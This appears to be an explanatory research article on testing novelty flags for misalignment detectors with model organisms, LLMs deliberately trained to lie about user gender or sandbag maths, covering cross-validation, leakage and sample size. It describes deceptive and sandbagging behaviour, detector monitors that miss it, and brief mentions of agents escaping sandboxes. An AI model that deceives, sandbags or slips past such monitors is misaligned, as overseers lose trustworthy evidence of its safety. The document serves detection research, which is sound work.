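# How much a few model organisms can show: leave-one-organism-out tests of novelty flags for misalignment detectors

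## What does a novelty flag claim, and how can planted misaligned models test it?

A misalignment detector is a method for finding out whether an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as lying to users or deliberately doing badly on a test. The systems here are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A detector computes a score from a model's transcripts, which record what users typed and what the model answered, or from its activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the text.

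A novelty flag is a rule that marks an input, or a whole model, as unlike the data developers used to train and validate a misalignment detector. It warns people who rely on the detector's score that nobody knows how far to trust it in such cases. Researchers can test whether the warning is useful by trying the flag on models they have deliberately made to misbehave.

### Planted misbehaviour

Testing a detector requires cases with a known answer, and these are hard to find for misalignment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which a transcript doesn't show directly. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, point to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their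 sandboxes and hacked companies. But these incidents come without a label for the model's beliefs, and without a well-behaved version of the same model for comparison. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives similar reasons for avoiding natural cases, namely that the truth about them is often unknown and confounding differences are hard to control.

To test detectors against a known answer, researchers usually plant the fault themselves. They train a language model to have a particular misaligned behaviour, and call the result a model organism. The name comes from biology, and the speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory to understand it. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) made the case for the approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* when, by their account,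 there was almost no strong empirical evidence of the most worrying failures, such as a model that tricks the people training it. One use they proposed was to find out which techniques catch deception that the experimenters already know is there.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built thirteen organisms in *Did you lie?*. To plant each hidden behaviour, they wrote a description of it and had a language model write about 2,000 questions, some to bring the behaviour out and others to mark its limits. The base model answered these with the description in its prompt, and another model made small corrections. The researchers then removed the description and trained the base model on the corrected answers, so that the behaviour no longer depended on any instruction. One organism assumes every user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, yet denies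 knowing the user's gender when asked. Another does badly on maths questions in English but performs normally in any other language.

Experimenters can plant a behaviour in a model more easily than a motive. Smith and colleagues point out that fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may produce only a reflex when the experimenter wanted a strategy. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

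Training can also damage a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 released organisms that hide a rule for deciding whether to buy a car. General chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the base model's score, and the naturalness of the organisms' written reasoning to 46.7%. An organism that writes strangely because of such damage will look novel whatever its hidden behaviour is, so a novelty flag may fire on it only because of the damage.

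### From scores to a verdict on the detector

Detectors come in several kinds. A probe is a small classifier that maps a model's activations to a number between 0 and 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues train theirs to return 1 for statements the model believes are false. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a conversation is safe. Cooney and colleagues also tested a judge that reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and a classifier that uses the probabilities the model assigns to particular replies.

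The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector gives three misaligned transcripts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest transcripts 0.5 and 0.2. The misaligned transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would not change the AUROC. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors with different scales, but a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a developer has set the alarm threshold correctly.

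The AUROC, computed from one organism's misaligned transcripts and a matching set of honest ones, measures how well the detector does on that organism. The detector fails if its AUROC falls below a threshold fixed in advance. With the threshold at 0.80, the detector in the example passes. If the lowest misaligned score had been 0.1 instead of 0.4, the AUROC would be 4/6, or 0.67, and the detector would fail. The threshold has to be set first because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can choose which organisms count as failures.

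Such failures do occur. Cooney and colleagues' detectors based on activations or reply probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were simply told to lie. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.) On the thirteen trained organisms, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The detectors still returned scores, so a developer who had validated them only on instructed lies would have had no reason to doubt them.

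### Two measures of novelty

A novelty score measures how far a new transcript lies from familiar ones, without asking whether anything is wrong with it. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance of the activations. The researcher collects activations on familiar transcripts and computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. A new transcript with activations $h$ then lies at distance

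$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by the spread of the familiar data along it. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a transcript 5 units from the mean along the first has a distance of 0.5, which is within the usual range. A transcript 5 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 5, which is far outside it. The straight-line distance would be 5 for both.

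Perplexity works from the text. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and for a text of $T$ tokens

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations, so that high perplexity would indicate text unlike those conversations. To turn either score into a flag, the developer sets a cut-off, typically one that only a small share of familiar transcripts, such as 1%, exceed.

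Both scores can miss anomalies. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a short anomaly barely changes it. If a model gives each token of a 200-token conversation a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.0. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, it rises only to about 2.3. Activations may not reflect the relevant difference at all, since a model need not represent distinctions that never mattered in its training. Feng and colleagues offer this as the reason several new kinds of misbehaviour looked familiar by their activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to all methods based on a classifier's internal features, because being far away in feature space is not the same as being outside the training distribution.

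### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

When a novelty flag fires, a user can directly conclude only that the input is unusual. The detector can be right or wrong on both familiar and unusual inputs. Even a flag that measures novelty perfectly is useless for deciding when to trust the detector unless the detector is more likely to fail on unusual inputs.

A novelty score can flag inputs that the detector handles correctly, and it can miss inputs on which the detector fails. MOOD, the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built, contains an example of each. On harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, their guard model raised no false alarms, but the guard model combined with a Mahalanobis novelty score flagged 98.4% of them. On two sets of conversations where an assistant deceives the user about its use of software tools, the guard model caught less than 3%, and the combination still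 caught less than 9%.

The same problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) observes that work on out-of-distribution detection usually states the aim of catching a classifier's mistakes, but scores methods on whether they can pick out images labelled as outliers, regardless of whether the classifier got those images right. A method can therefore be rewarded for rejecting an image that the classifier would have handled correctly, and for accepting a familiar-looking image that the classifier got wrong.

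When they scored methods on the errors left after filtering, the ranking changed. Mahalanobis distance did well when the new images were very different from the old. For a classifier trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects and animals, it left an average error rate of 4.9%, against 5.3% for a simple baseline using the classifier's highest class probability. On wildlife photographs with a subtler shift, it left 17.0%, against 7.1% for the baseline. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, where outlier scores added a good deal under large shifts but little under small ones.

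Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a classifier's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect outlier detector by using the true labels. When the outliers were images of new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images. The share was lower for other kinds of shift. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats detecting novelty and detecting errors as separate monitoring tasks, and tests its framework on runway detection for landing aircraft.

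These percentages come from image classifiers, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for misalignment detectors. But the flaw in the scoring applies to both. A study reporting that a flag separates new organisms from old ones has tested whether the organisms are unusual, but not whether the flag is useful.

### Four outcomes for an organism

A novelty flag can apply to a single input or to a whole model. A flag on one conversation can send that conversation to a human reviewer. A flag on a model helps a developer decide whether to rely on the detector for that model at all, for example when the detector finds no misalignment in a new model and the developer wants to count that as evidence of safety. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition of novelty that works at this level, under which a set of images is out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on the set drops below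 a chosen threshold. Novelty in this sense is a property of the set rather than of any single image, and detector failure as measured by AUROC is likewise a property of a set of transcripts.

A flag for whole models therefore has to combine many transcripts into one verdict. It might fire when more than 10% of a model's transcripts exceed the cut-off for single inputs. The 10% is arbitrary and, like the failure threshold, must be set before anyone looks at the results. A flag with this threshold could miss an organism that behaves oddly in two transcripts out of a hundred.

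With one verdict from the flag and one on the detector, each organism falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector works on the organism | Detector fails on the organism |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag fires** | False alarm: people distrust a sound result | Useful warning: people know to look elsewhere for evidence |
| **Flag does not fire** | Justified reliance on the detector | Unflagged failure: people trust a worthless result |

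A false alarm takes up time and may delay a good model, but it prompts someone to investigate, and they can then correct it. When Feng and colleagues added just 20 of the Swahili conversations to the data behind their Mahalanobis score, the false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%. An unflagged failure prompts no such correction. People take the detector's low score as a sign of safety and the absence of a flag as a reason to believe the score, so nobody examines the dangerous model. But counting only unflagged failures would favour a flag that fires on everything, so a fair test also needs organisms on which the detector works.

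To fill in the table, a researcher keeps an organism out of the training of both the detector and the flag, then records whether the flag fires and whether the detector fails. Each organism counts once, however many transcripts it has produced, so the thirteen organisms of Cooney and colleagues would supply thirteen entries. Larger collections exist, such as the 80 organisms that Wang and colleagues re-examined, but those 80 all hide rules for the same kind of purchase. The claim that unusualness predicts failure is about organisms. Its most important part is that the flag does not miss failures, and only organisms on which the detector fails can test that. If a detector failed on four of the thirteen, there would be four such cases.

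## How is leave-one-organism-out validation run, and what does it estimate?

In leave-one-organism-out validation, a researcher builds the detector and the flag from all the organisms but one, tests both on the organism left out, and repeats this until each organism has been left out once. Each round is called a fold, so eight organisms give eight folds. It is easy to let the left-out organism influence the detector or the flag by accident, and what the final average estimates is less obvious than it seems.

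### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has $k$ organisms, each with a set of misaligned transcripts and a matching set of honest ones. The researcher fixes the thresholds for the flag and for detector failure before looking at any results, then follows these steps for each organism $i$:

1. Set aside everything that came from organism $i$, including its honest transcripts.
2. Train the detector on the other $k-1$ organisms.
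3. Rebuild the flag's reference data from the same $k-1$ organisms. For a Mahalanobis score this means recomputing the mean and the covariance, and for perplexity it means fine-tuning the language model again.
4. Reset every cut-off that depends on data, such as the novelty score that only 1% of familiar transcripts exceed.
5. Score organism $i$. Record its flag rate (the share of its transcripts above the novelty cut-off) and the detector's AUROC on its misaligned and honest transcripts.
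6. Return organism $i$ to the collection and start again with the next one.

Step 5 computes a separate AUROC for each organism. Pooling all organisms' transcripts into a single AUROC would compare scores from $k$ separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.6 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

Refitting everything $k$ times takes little compute for a probe but a lot for a large guard model, so a researcher may look for a shortcut. In *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts for statistical models of grouped data, such as pupils within schools. The standard shortcut is to fit the model once to all the data, then reweight that fit to approximate one made without a given group. Its estimates were often unreliable because the full fit already contained parameters tailored to that group. Better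 approximations exist for such models, but with eight organisms it is simpler to refit eight times.

### An invented example

The eight organisms in this table and their results are invented. An organism counts as flagged if its flag rate exceeds 0.30, and the detector fails if its AUROC is below 0.80.

| Organism | Flag rate | Detector AUROC | Flagged? | Detector fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.97 | No | No |
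| B | 0.10 | 0.94 | No | No |
| C | 0.12 | 0.91 | No | No |
| D | 0.55 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.35 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 0.15 | 0.88 | No | No |
| G | 0.60 | 0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| H | 0.75 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |

The detector fails on E, G and H, and the flag fires on all three, so the flag's sensitivity (the share of failures it marks as novel) is 3 out of 3. The flag also fires on D, where the detector works well, which is one false alarm among the five organisms the detector handles. The mean AUROC is 0.85.

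### How the missing organism gets back in

Leakage occurs when the researcher fits anything using information about the held-out organism. The easiest way to cause it is to pool all the transcripts and split them at random. With five random folds, about four fifths of G's transcripts would be in the training data each time. The detector could then do well on the rest by learning G's turns of phrase, and its AUROC on G might rise above 0.80. The flag's reference data would also include G's transcripts, so G would be familiar and its flag rate would drop towards the 1% that the cut-off allows. G would move from "useful warning" to "justified reliance". E and H might too, which would leave no failures on which to test the flag.

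*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The AUROC was 0.996 with random five-fold splits of a large benchmark, but 0.912 when one whole dataset was held out at a time. Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. This doesn't fully explain the drop, because the gap between the two methods was 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. A detector study has the same weakness if all its misaligned transcripts come from organisms and all its honest ones come from the unmodified base model, because the detector may learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of misalignment.

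Leakage can occur even when all of an organism's transcripts are in the same fold. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for catching such errors, includes a deliberate example in which each subject's records stay in one fold. Adding one feature, the share of each subject's records labeled "case", raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.92 because the feature was calculated using the held-out subjects' labels. A researcher would make the same mistake by computing a "misalignment direction" from the activations of all eight organisms and giving it to the probe in every fold.

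Choosing a threshold can also leak information about the held-out organism, as the invented table shows. Suppose the researcher had not fixed the 0.30 in advance and instead looked for the threshold that catches every failure with the fewest false alarms. On all eight organisms, any value between 0.15 and 0.35 does this. It catches E, G and H and wrongly flags only D, so the flag appears to have perfect sensitivity.

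If we hold out E and choose the cut-off from the other seven organisms, treating their flag rates as given, the remaining failures are G at 0.60 and H at 0.75. The highest rate among the organisms that the detector handles is D's 0.55, so the best cut-off lies between 0.55 and 0.60. E's rate of 0.35 is well below that, so the flag misses E. When we hold out G or H instead, E is still in the set and keeps the cut-off low, so the flag catches both. The sensitivity is therefore 2 out of 3, whereas the earlier perfect score depended on using E's own flag rate to choose the cut-off.

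Other design choices can leak in the same way. A probe reads activations at a particular layer and token, and Fomin found that the best token varied between datasets. On one dataset, accuracy was 65% at the last token before the model's answer and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On another, the figures were 29% and 71%. Someone who chose the better position for each dataset after seeing the results could report 65% and 71%, though no single position gives both. Feng and colleagues avoid this leak by using only familiar conversations to set their thresholds and the novelty score's weight.

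When a choice has to be made using the organisms, the researcher can nest one validation inside another. With E held out, they leave out each of the other seven in turn, pick the layer that does best on average, train on all seven with that layer, and only then score E. With three candidate layers, this takes 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 fits per held-out organism, or 176 for all eight. The chosen layer may differ between folds, which is fine because the validation tests the whole method, including how the layer is chosen.

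### What to hold out

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend holding out whatever kind of unit will be new when the system is in use. If a classifier will see new patients, both eyes of a patient belong in the same fold, and if it will be used at new hospitals, whole hospitals have to be left out. They point out that repeating a split at the wrong level makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure performance on new units of the kind the system will face.

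Misalignment detectors are usually applied to new models, so the unit held out here is the organism. If several organisms share a training recipe that the next model won't, the researcher should hold out the whole family. For a similar reason, Fomin compared holding out single datasets with holding out entire categories of attack. For a large collection, group k-fold validation takes less compute because it holds out several organisms at once, such as ten of 80 in each of eight folds. A stratified version also tries to give every fold a similar mix of classes, though an exact match may be impossible because each organism must stay in one fold.

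Some studies rightly don't hold out the organism being tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes with each organism's own adapter loaded, the small set of added weights that carries the planted behaviour. The four types of probe had median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91 over eight organisms, and all did worst on one that deliberately underperforms at maths, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64. These results are relevant to a developer who has a suspect model's weights and so can train probes the same way. They don't show how well a detector trained on some organisms would work on another without refitting, which is when a novelty flag is supposed to help.

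### These organisms or new ones

The target quantity is what an estimate is meant to approximate. For the mean AUROC of 0.85 in the invented table, it could be performance on further transcripts from A to H, or performance on an organism that nobody has built yet. Riha and colleagues draw the same distinction between a new observation in a known group and an entirely new group. If a developer only cared about further transcripts from A to H, a random split of transcripts would be the right test, because those organisms would be in the training data.

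Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out what leaving out a whole source estimates. Write $M(f_{-i},O_i)$ for the AUROC on organism $i$ of a detector trained on the others. The validation result is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}M(f_{-i},O_i)$$

They assume that the sources are independent draws from one population. No source is then special, so every term in the sum has the same expected value, and

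$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]=\mathbb{E}\big[M(f_{k-1},O_{\text{new}})\big]$$

Here $f_{k-1}$ is a detector trained on $k-1$ randomly drawn organisms and $O_{\text{new}}$ is one more draw. Geras and Sutton state the result for average prediction error, but the symmetry argument also applies to AUROC. The expected score from a random split is instead the detector's performance on sources already in the training data.

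In a test on Amazon product reviews, the sources were ten product categories, and a simple classifier judged whether each review was positive. With more categories or reviews, the leave-one-source-out estimate approached the true error on a new category. The random-split estimate levelled off below the true error, and more data did not correct it.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared random splits with leaving out whole sources, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They trained on four sources, estimated performance by cross-validation within those four, and compared the estimate with the result on the fifth. For one neural network, random splits overestimated the AUROC by 0.112 on average, while leaving out whole sources gave an average error of −0.006. Errors from leaving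 out sources varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.137 against 0.113 for random splits, so a single estimate could still be far off.

The assumption of independent draws is harder to defend for model organisms than for product categories, because researchers don't sample organisms from a population. They build the ones they think of, with the training methods they have. At best, then, the "new organism" in the formula is one that similar researchers might have built in a similar way. Applying the result to a model that became misaligned on its own requires a further argument that no form of cross-validation can provide.

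### More data from the same sources

Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, show that an out-of-source error estimate converges to its target as the number of observations grows, even if the number of sources stays the same. This may seem to imply that enough transcripts from eight organisms would establish how well a detector does on a ninth.

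It doesn't, because of how they define the error. They assume $k$ fixed sources, with a share $p_j$ of the data coming from source $j$. A new observation comes from one of these same sources, with the same probabilities, and a rule trained on a different one of them makes the prediction. If $e_{jl}$ is the expected loss when a rule trained on source $l$ predicts an observation from source $j$, the target is

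$$\mu=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\sum_{l\neq j}p_l\,e_{jl}$$

Every term refers to a pair of sources that are already available. With more data from each source, the trained rules stabilize and the average losses become more precise, so under mild conditions the variance of the estimate goes to zero.

One of their simulations has three normally distributed sources with means of 0, 2 and 5. The rule predicts the average of its training source, and the loss is the squared error. With 100 observations the estimate had a variance of 11.5, and with 10,000 it had a variance of 0.12 around a true value of 18.0. If a fourth source had a mean of 20 and a variance of 1, the same three averages, weighted by the same shares, would predict it with an expected squared error of about 291. The 10,000 observations give an excellent estimate of the 18.0 but no information about the error on the fourth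 source.

Afendras and Markatou's definition also differs from Geras and Sutton's in training on one source at a time. They object to pooling the training sources because the differences between them can cancel out. If three sources have means of −10, 0 and 10, the average of the outer two predicts the middle one almost perfectly, though each alone would miss it by 10. The objection has some merit as a matter of definition, but a developer would normally train a detector on all the available organisms together, so the pooled version is closer to practice.

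### A method or a particular detector

Each of the eight detectors behind the invented table learned from seven organisms, but a developer would train the final detector on all eight. More variety in training usually helps, so the estimate is probably a little pessimistic. Leinonen and colleagues explain that extra folds cannot remove this bias, because the only remedy is another source. In their own data, the bias was small. For three of the four types of model, leaving out whole sources gave AUROC estimates within about 0.01 of the true value on average, and for the fourth, the estimates were 0.03 too low.

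The direction of the bias is less clear for the flag. Adding an eighth organism to the reference data makes the next one look more familiar, which lowers its flag rate. It may also improve the detector and so make failures less likely. If the flag rate falls faster than the failure rate, the final flag will miss more of the failures than estimated from the eight folds.

The cross-validation estimate can also differ from the error of the detector in use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that, in ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population than as estimating the error of the model fitted to the data in hand.

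The proof uses the standard fact that, for given inputs, the coefficients fitted by least squares are statistically independent of the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. So if an unlucky set of outcomes produces a poor model, cross-validation on those outcomes is no more likely to reveal it than cross-validation on a different set of outcomes for the same inputs. The same holds for a single split into training and test data.

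The exact result from Bates and colleagues applies to least-squares regression on independent data, so it may not carry over to a probe trained on model organisms. But they cite earlier work that found only a weak link between cross-validation estimates and the error of the particular model in other settings too. It is safer to read the 0.85 as an estimate of the average performance of detectors trained on seven organisms of this general kind and tested on another, taken over the sets of organisms that might have been built. The detector built from these particular eight may do better or worse.

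### When the rule for predicting failure is itself learned

The flag in the invented table uses a fixed cut-off of 0.30. A researcher might instead learn a rule, such as a logistic regression that uses an organism's flag rate and perplexity to predict the probability that the detector fails on it. Each organism is then a single case labelled "fails" or "works". The obvious check is to leave out one organism at a time, collect the eight predictions, and compute an AUROC from them.

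This check can give a rule with no information an AUROC of 0, when it should get 0.5. Suppose the rule returns the share of failures among its training organisms. When the held-out organism is E, G or H, two of the remaining seven are failures, so the rule returns 2/7, or 0.29. When it is one of the other five, all three failures remain, so the rule returns 3/7, or 0.43. Every failing organism therefore gets a lower score than every working one, which puts all 15 pairs in the wrong order.

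Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe this problem and show that it affects ordinary methods. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Strong regularisation, which keeps predictions close to the average, lowered this to 0. The error can also inflate the score. A rule that returns the negative of the training share gets a perfect 1 without using any information about the cases.

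In reruns of four published medical analyses, correcting the problem raised the AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021. It is more of a concern with eight organisms. Removing one case from 250 changes the share of failures in the training data by less than half a percentage point, but with seven training organisms that share differs by 1/7, or 14 points, depending on whether the held-out organism is a failure. A rule whose predictions stay near the training average could therefore contain a real signal and still score worse than guessing.

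They fix this by removing one more case from each training set, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the held-out one. If E is held out, one of the five working organisms is also removed, and if A is held out, one of the three failing organisms is. Either way, the training set has two failing and four working organisms. The uninformative rule now returns 1/3 every time, so all the pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be. Balancing the folds would not work because no group smaller than all eight contains failing and working organisms in the ratio of three to five.

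With so few organisms, the result may depend on which one the random draw removes. The researcher can avoid this by trying every possible removal and averaging the predictions for each held-out organism, which takes 30 fits. But each of the 30 fitted rules learns from only two failing organisms.

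## Why do thousands of transcripts not make up for a few organisms?

Transcripts are much easier to collect than organisms. A researcher can get more transcripts by running an organism for longer, but another organism takes a new behaviour, new training data and another round of training. Suppose each of the eight organisms in the invented example supplied 500 transcripts, or 4,000 in all. For predicting how the detector would do on a new organism, those 4,000 transcripts are not much better than eight exact measurements, one per organism.

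### Two sources of variance

The AUROC measured on organism $i$ has three parts:

$$A_i=\mu+b_i+e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the detector's mean true AUROC over all the organisms that similar researchers might have built. The term $b_i$ is the difference between its true AUROC on organism $i$ and that mean, and the variance of $b_i$, $\tau^2$, measures the between-organism variation. The term $e_i$ is sampling noise from the particular transcripts that organism $i$ produced. With $m$ transcripts per organism, its variance is $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance contributed by a single transcript. This formula is exact for a score that averages over transcripts, and roughly right for an AUROC if the mix of misaligned and honest transcripts stays the same.

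The mean over $k$ organisms misses $\mu$ by the average of the $b_i$ plus the average of the $e_i$. Variances of independent terms add up, and averaging $k$ independent terms divides their variance by $k$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{km}$$

Only the second term contains $m$. More transcripts from G would make the estimate of the detector's AUROC on G more precise, but they would not help predict how far the AUROC on the next organism will be from the mean. The formula treats the folds as independent, but they are not, because any two of the eight detectors share six of their seven training organisms.

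In the invented table, the eight AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.118. The standard error of the mean, which is the typical distance between the estimate and its target, is 0.118/√8, or 0.042. This already includes both the differences between organisms and the noise from using a limited number of transcripts, since both affect the measured AUROCs. If the noise on each organism's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.02 with 500 transcripts, subtracting its variance leaves a variance of 0.118² − 0.02² = 0.0135 for the organisms themselves, or a standard deviation of 0.116. With unlimited transcripts, the standard error would fall only to 0.116/√8, or 0.041.

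The same two variances give the standard error for other designs:

| Organisms | Transcripts per organism | Total transcripts | Standard error of the mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 0.037 |
| 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 0.030 |

Sixteen organisms with 25 transcripts each give a more precise mean AUROC than eight organisms with any number of transcripts. This depends on the detector's true AUROC differing between organisms. The measured AUROCs run from 0.66 to 0.97, a range that noise of 0.02 could hardly produce. If the true AUROC were the same on all eight organisms, $\tau^2$ would be zero and the 4,000 transcripts would count in full.

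### What 4,000 transcripts are worth

The intraclass correlation expresses the same point as a share of the variance. It needs a score for each transcript, such as 1 if the detector classifies the transcript correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ now stand for the between-organism and within-organism variances of that score, the intraclass correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

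$\rho$ is also the correlation between two transcripts from the same organism. It is 0 when transcripts from one organism are no more alike than transcripts from different ones, and 1 when every transcript from an organism gives the same result, so that one transcript per organism would be enough.

Putting $\rho$ into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{km}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

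The fraction in front is the variance that $km$ independent transcripts would have. The bracket is the design effect, a term from survey sampling for how much the grouping inflates that variance. With 8 organisms, 500 transcripts each and $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.3 = 150.7. The 4,000 transcripts therefore carry as much information as 4,000/150.7, or about 26.5, independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is too small by a factor of about 12. Those 26.5 would be single transcripts, each from a different organism, so the study isn't equivalent to one with 26 organisms and 500 transcripts from each.

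As $m$ grows, the effective number of transcripts approaches a limit of $k/\rho$, here 26.7. Doubling the transcripts to 8,000 would raise it only from 26.5 to 26.6. For a single group, the limit is $1/\rho$. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same calculation to language models that rate the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

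Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe a planned trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. The planners wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which would take 385 women per arm if they could assign women individually. At an intraclass correlation of 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough. At 0.07, the trial would need at least 27 teams per arm (385 × 0.07), so with 20 it could not achieve that 80% chance however many women each team recruited.

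Intraclass correlations vary widely in language-model benchmarks. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per rule, they averaged 0.90 across 30 models. The design effect was about 40, making the benchmark equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.001 when it compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subject categories. But each category held about 859 questions, so the median design effect was still 1.88. For one pair with a correlation of 0.036, it was 31.5. An organism with 500 transcripts is a similarly large group, so even a correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 6.

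Researchers rarely know $\rho$ in advance, and eight organisms give only a rough estimate of it. Baygin and colleagues calculate that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are worth about 48 independent segments when the correlation is 0.6. Because the correlation is so uncertain, they think it is usually safer to judge sample size mainly by the number of people, which in a detector study corresponds to the number of organisms.

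### An interval for a different question

Suppose a researcher computes a 95% interval from the 4,000 transcripts and ignores which organism each came from. With noise of 0.02 per organism, the mean has a standard error of 0.02/√8, or about 0.007, so the interval runs from about 0.836 to 0.864. The arithmetic is correct, and if A to H produced fresh transcripts, their mean AUROC would probably be close to that range.

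But suppose the researchers had built a second organism like A, with an AUROC of 0.97, instead of G. The mean would have been 0.889, well outside the interval. The interval does not account for this change because it treats the choice of organisms as fixed, so it supports only a claim about A to H.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly such intervals can fail. The experiment repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, 3.9 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about 13.5 points wide, so they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% with 10.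 The intraclass correlation was 0.74, and at that level going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Confusion about the unit can also make a rate hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that, for four prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive single responses, and the count of four prompts doesn't determine the rate among the 1,640 responses.

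### Standard errors that respect the groups

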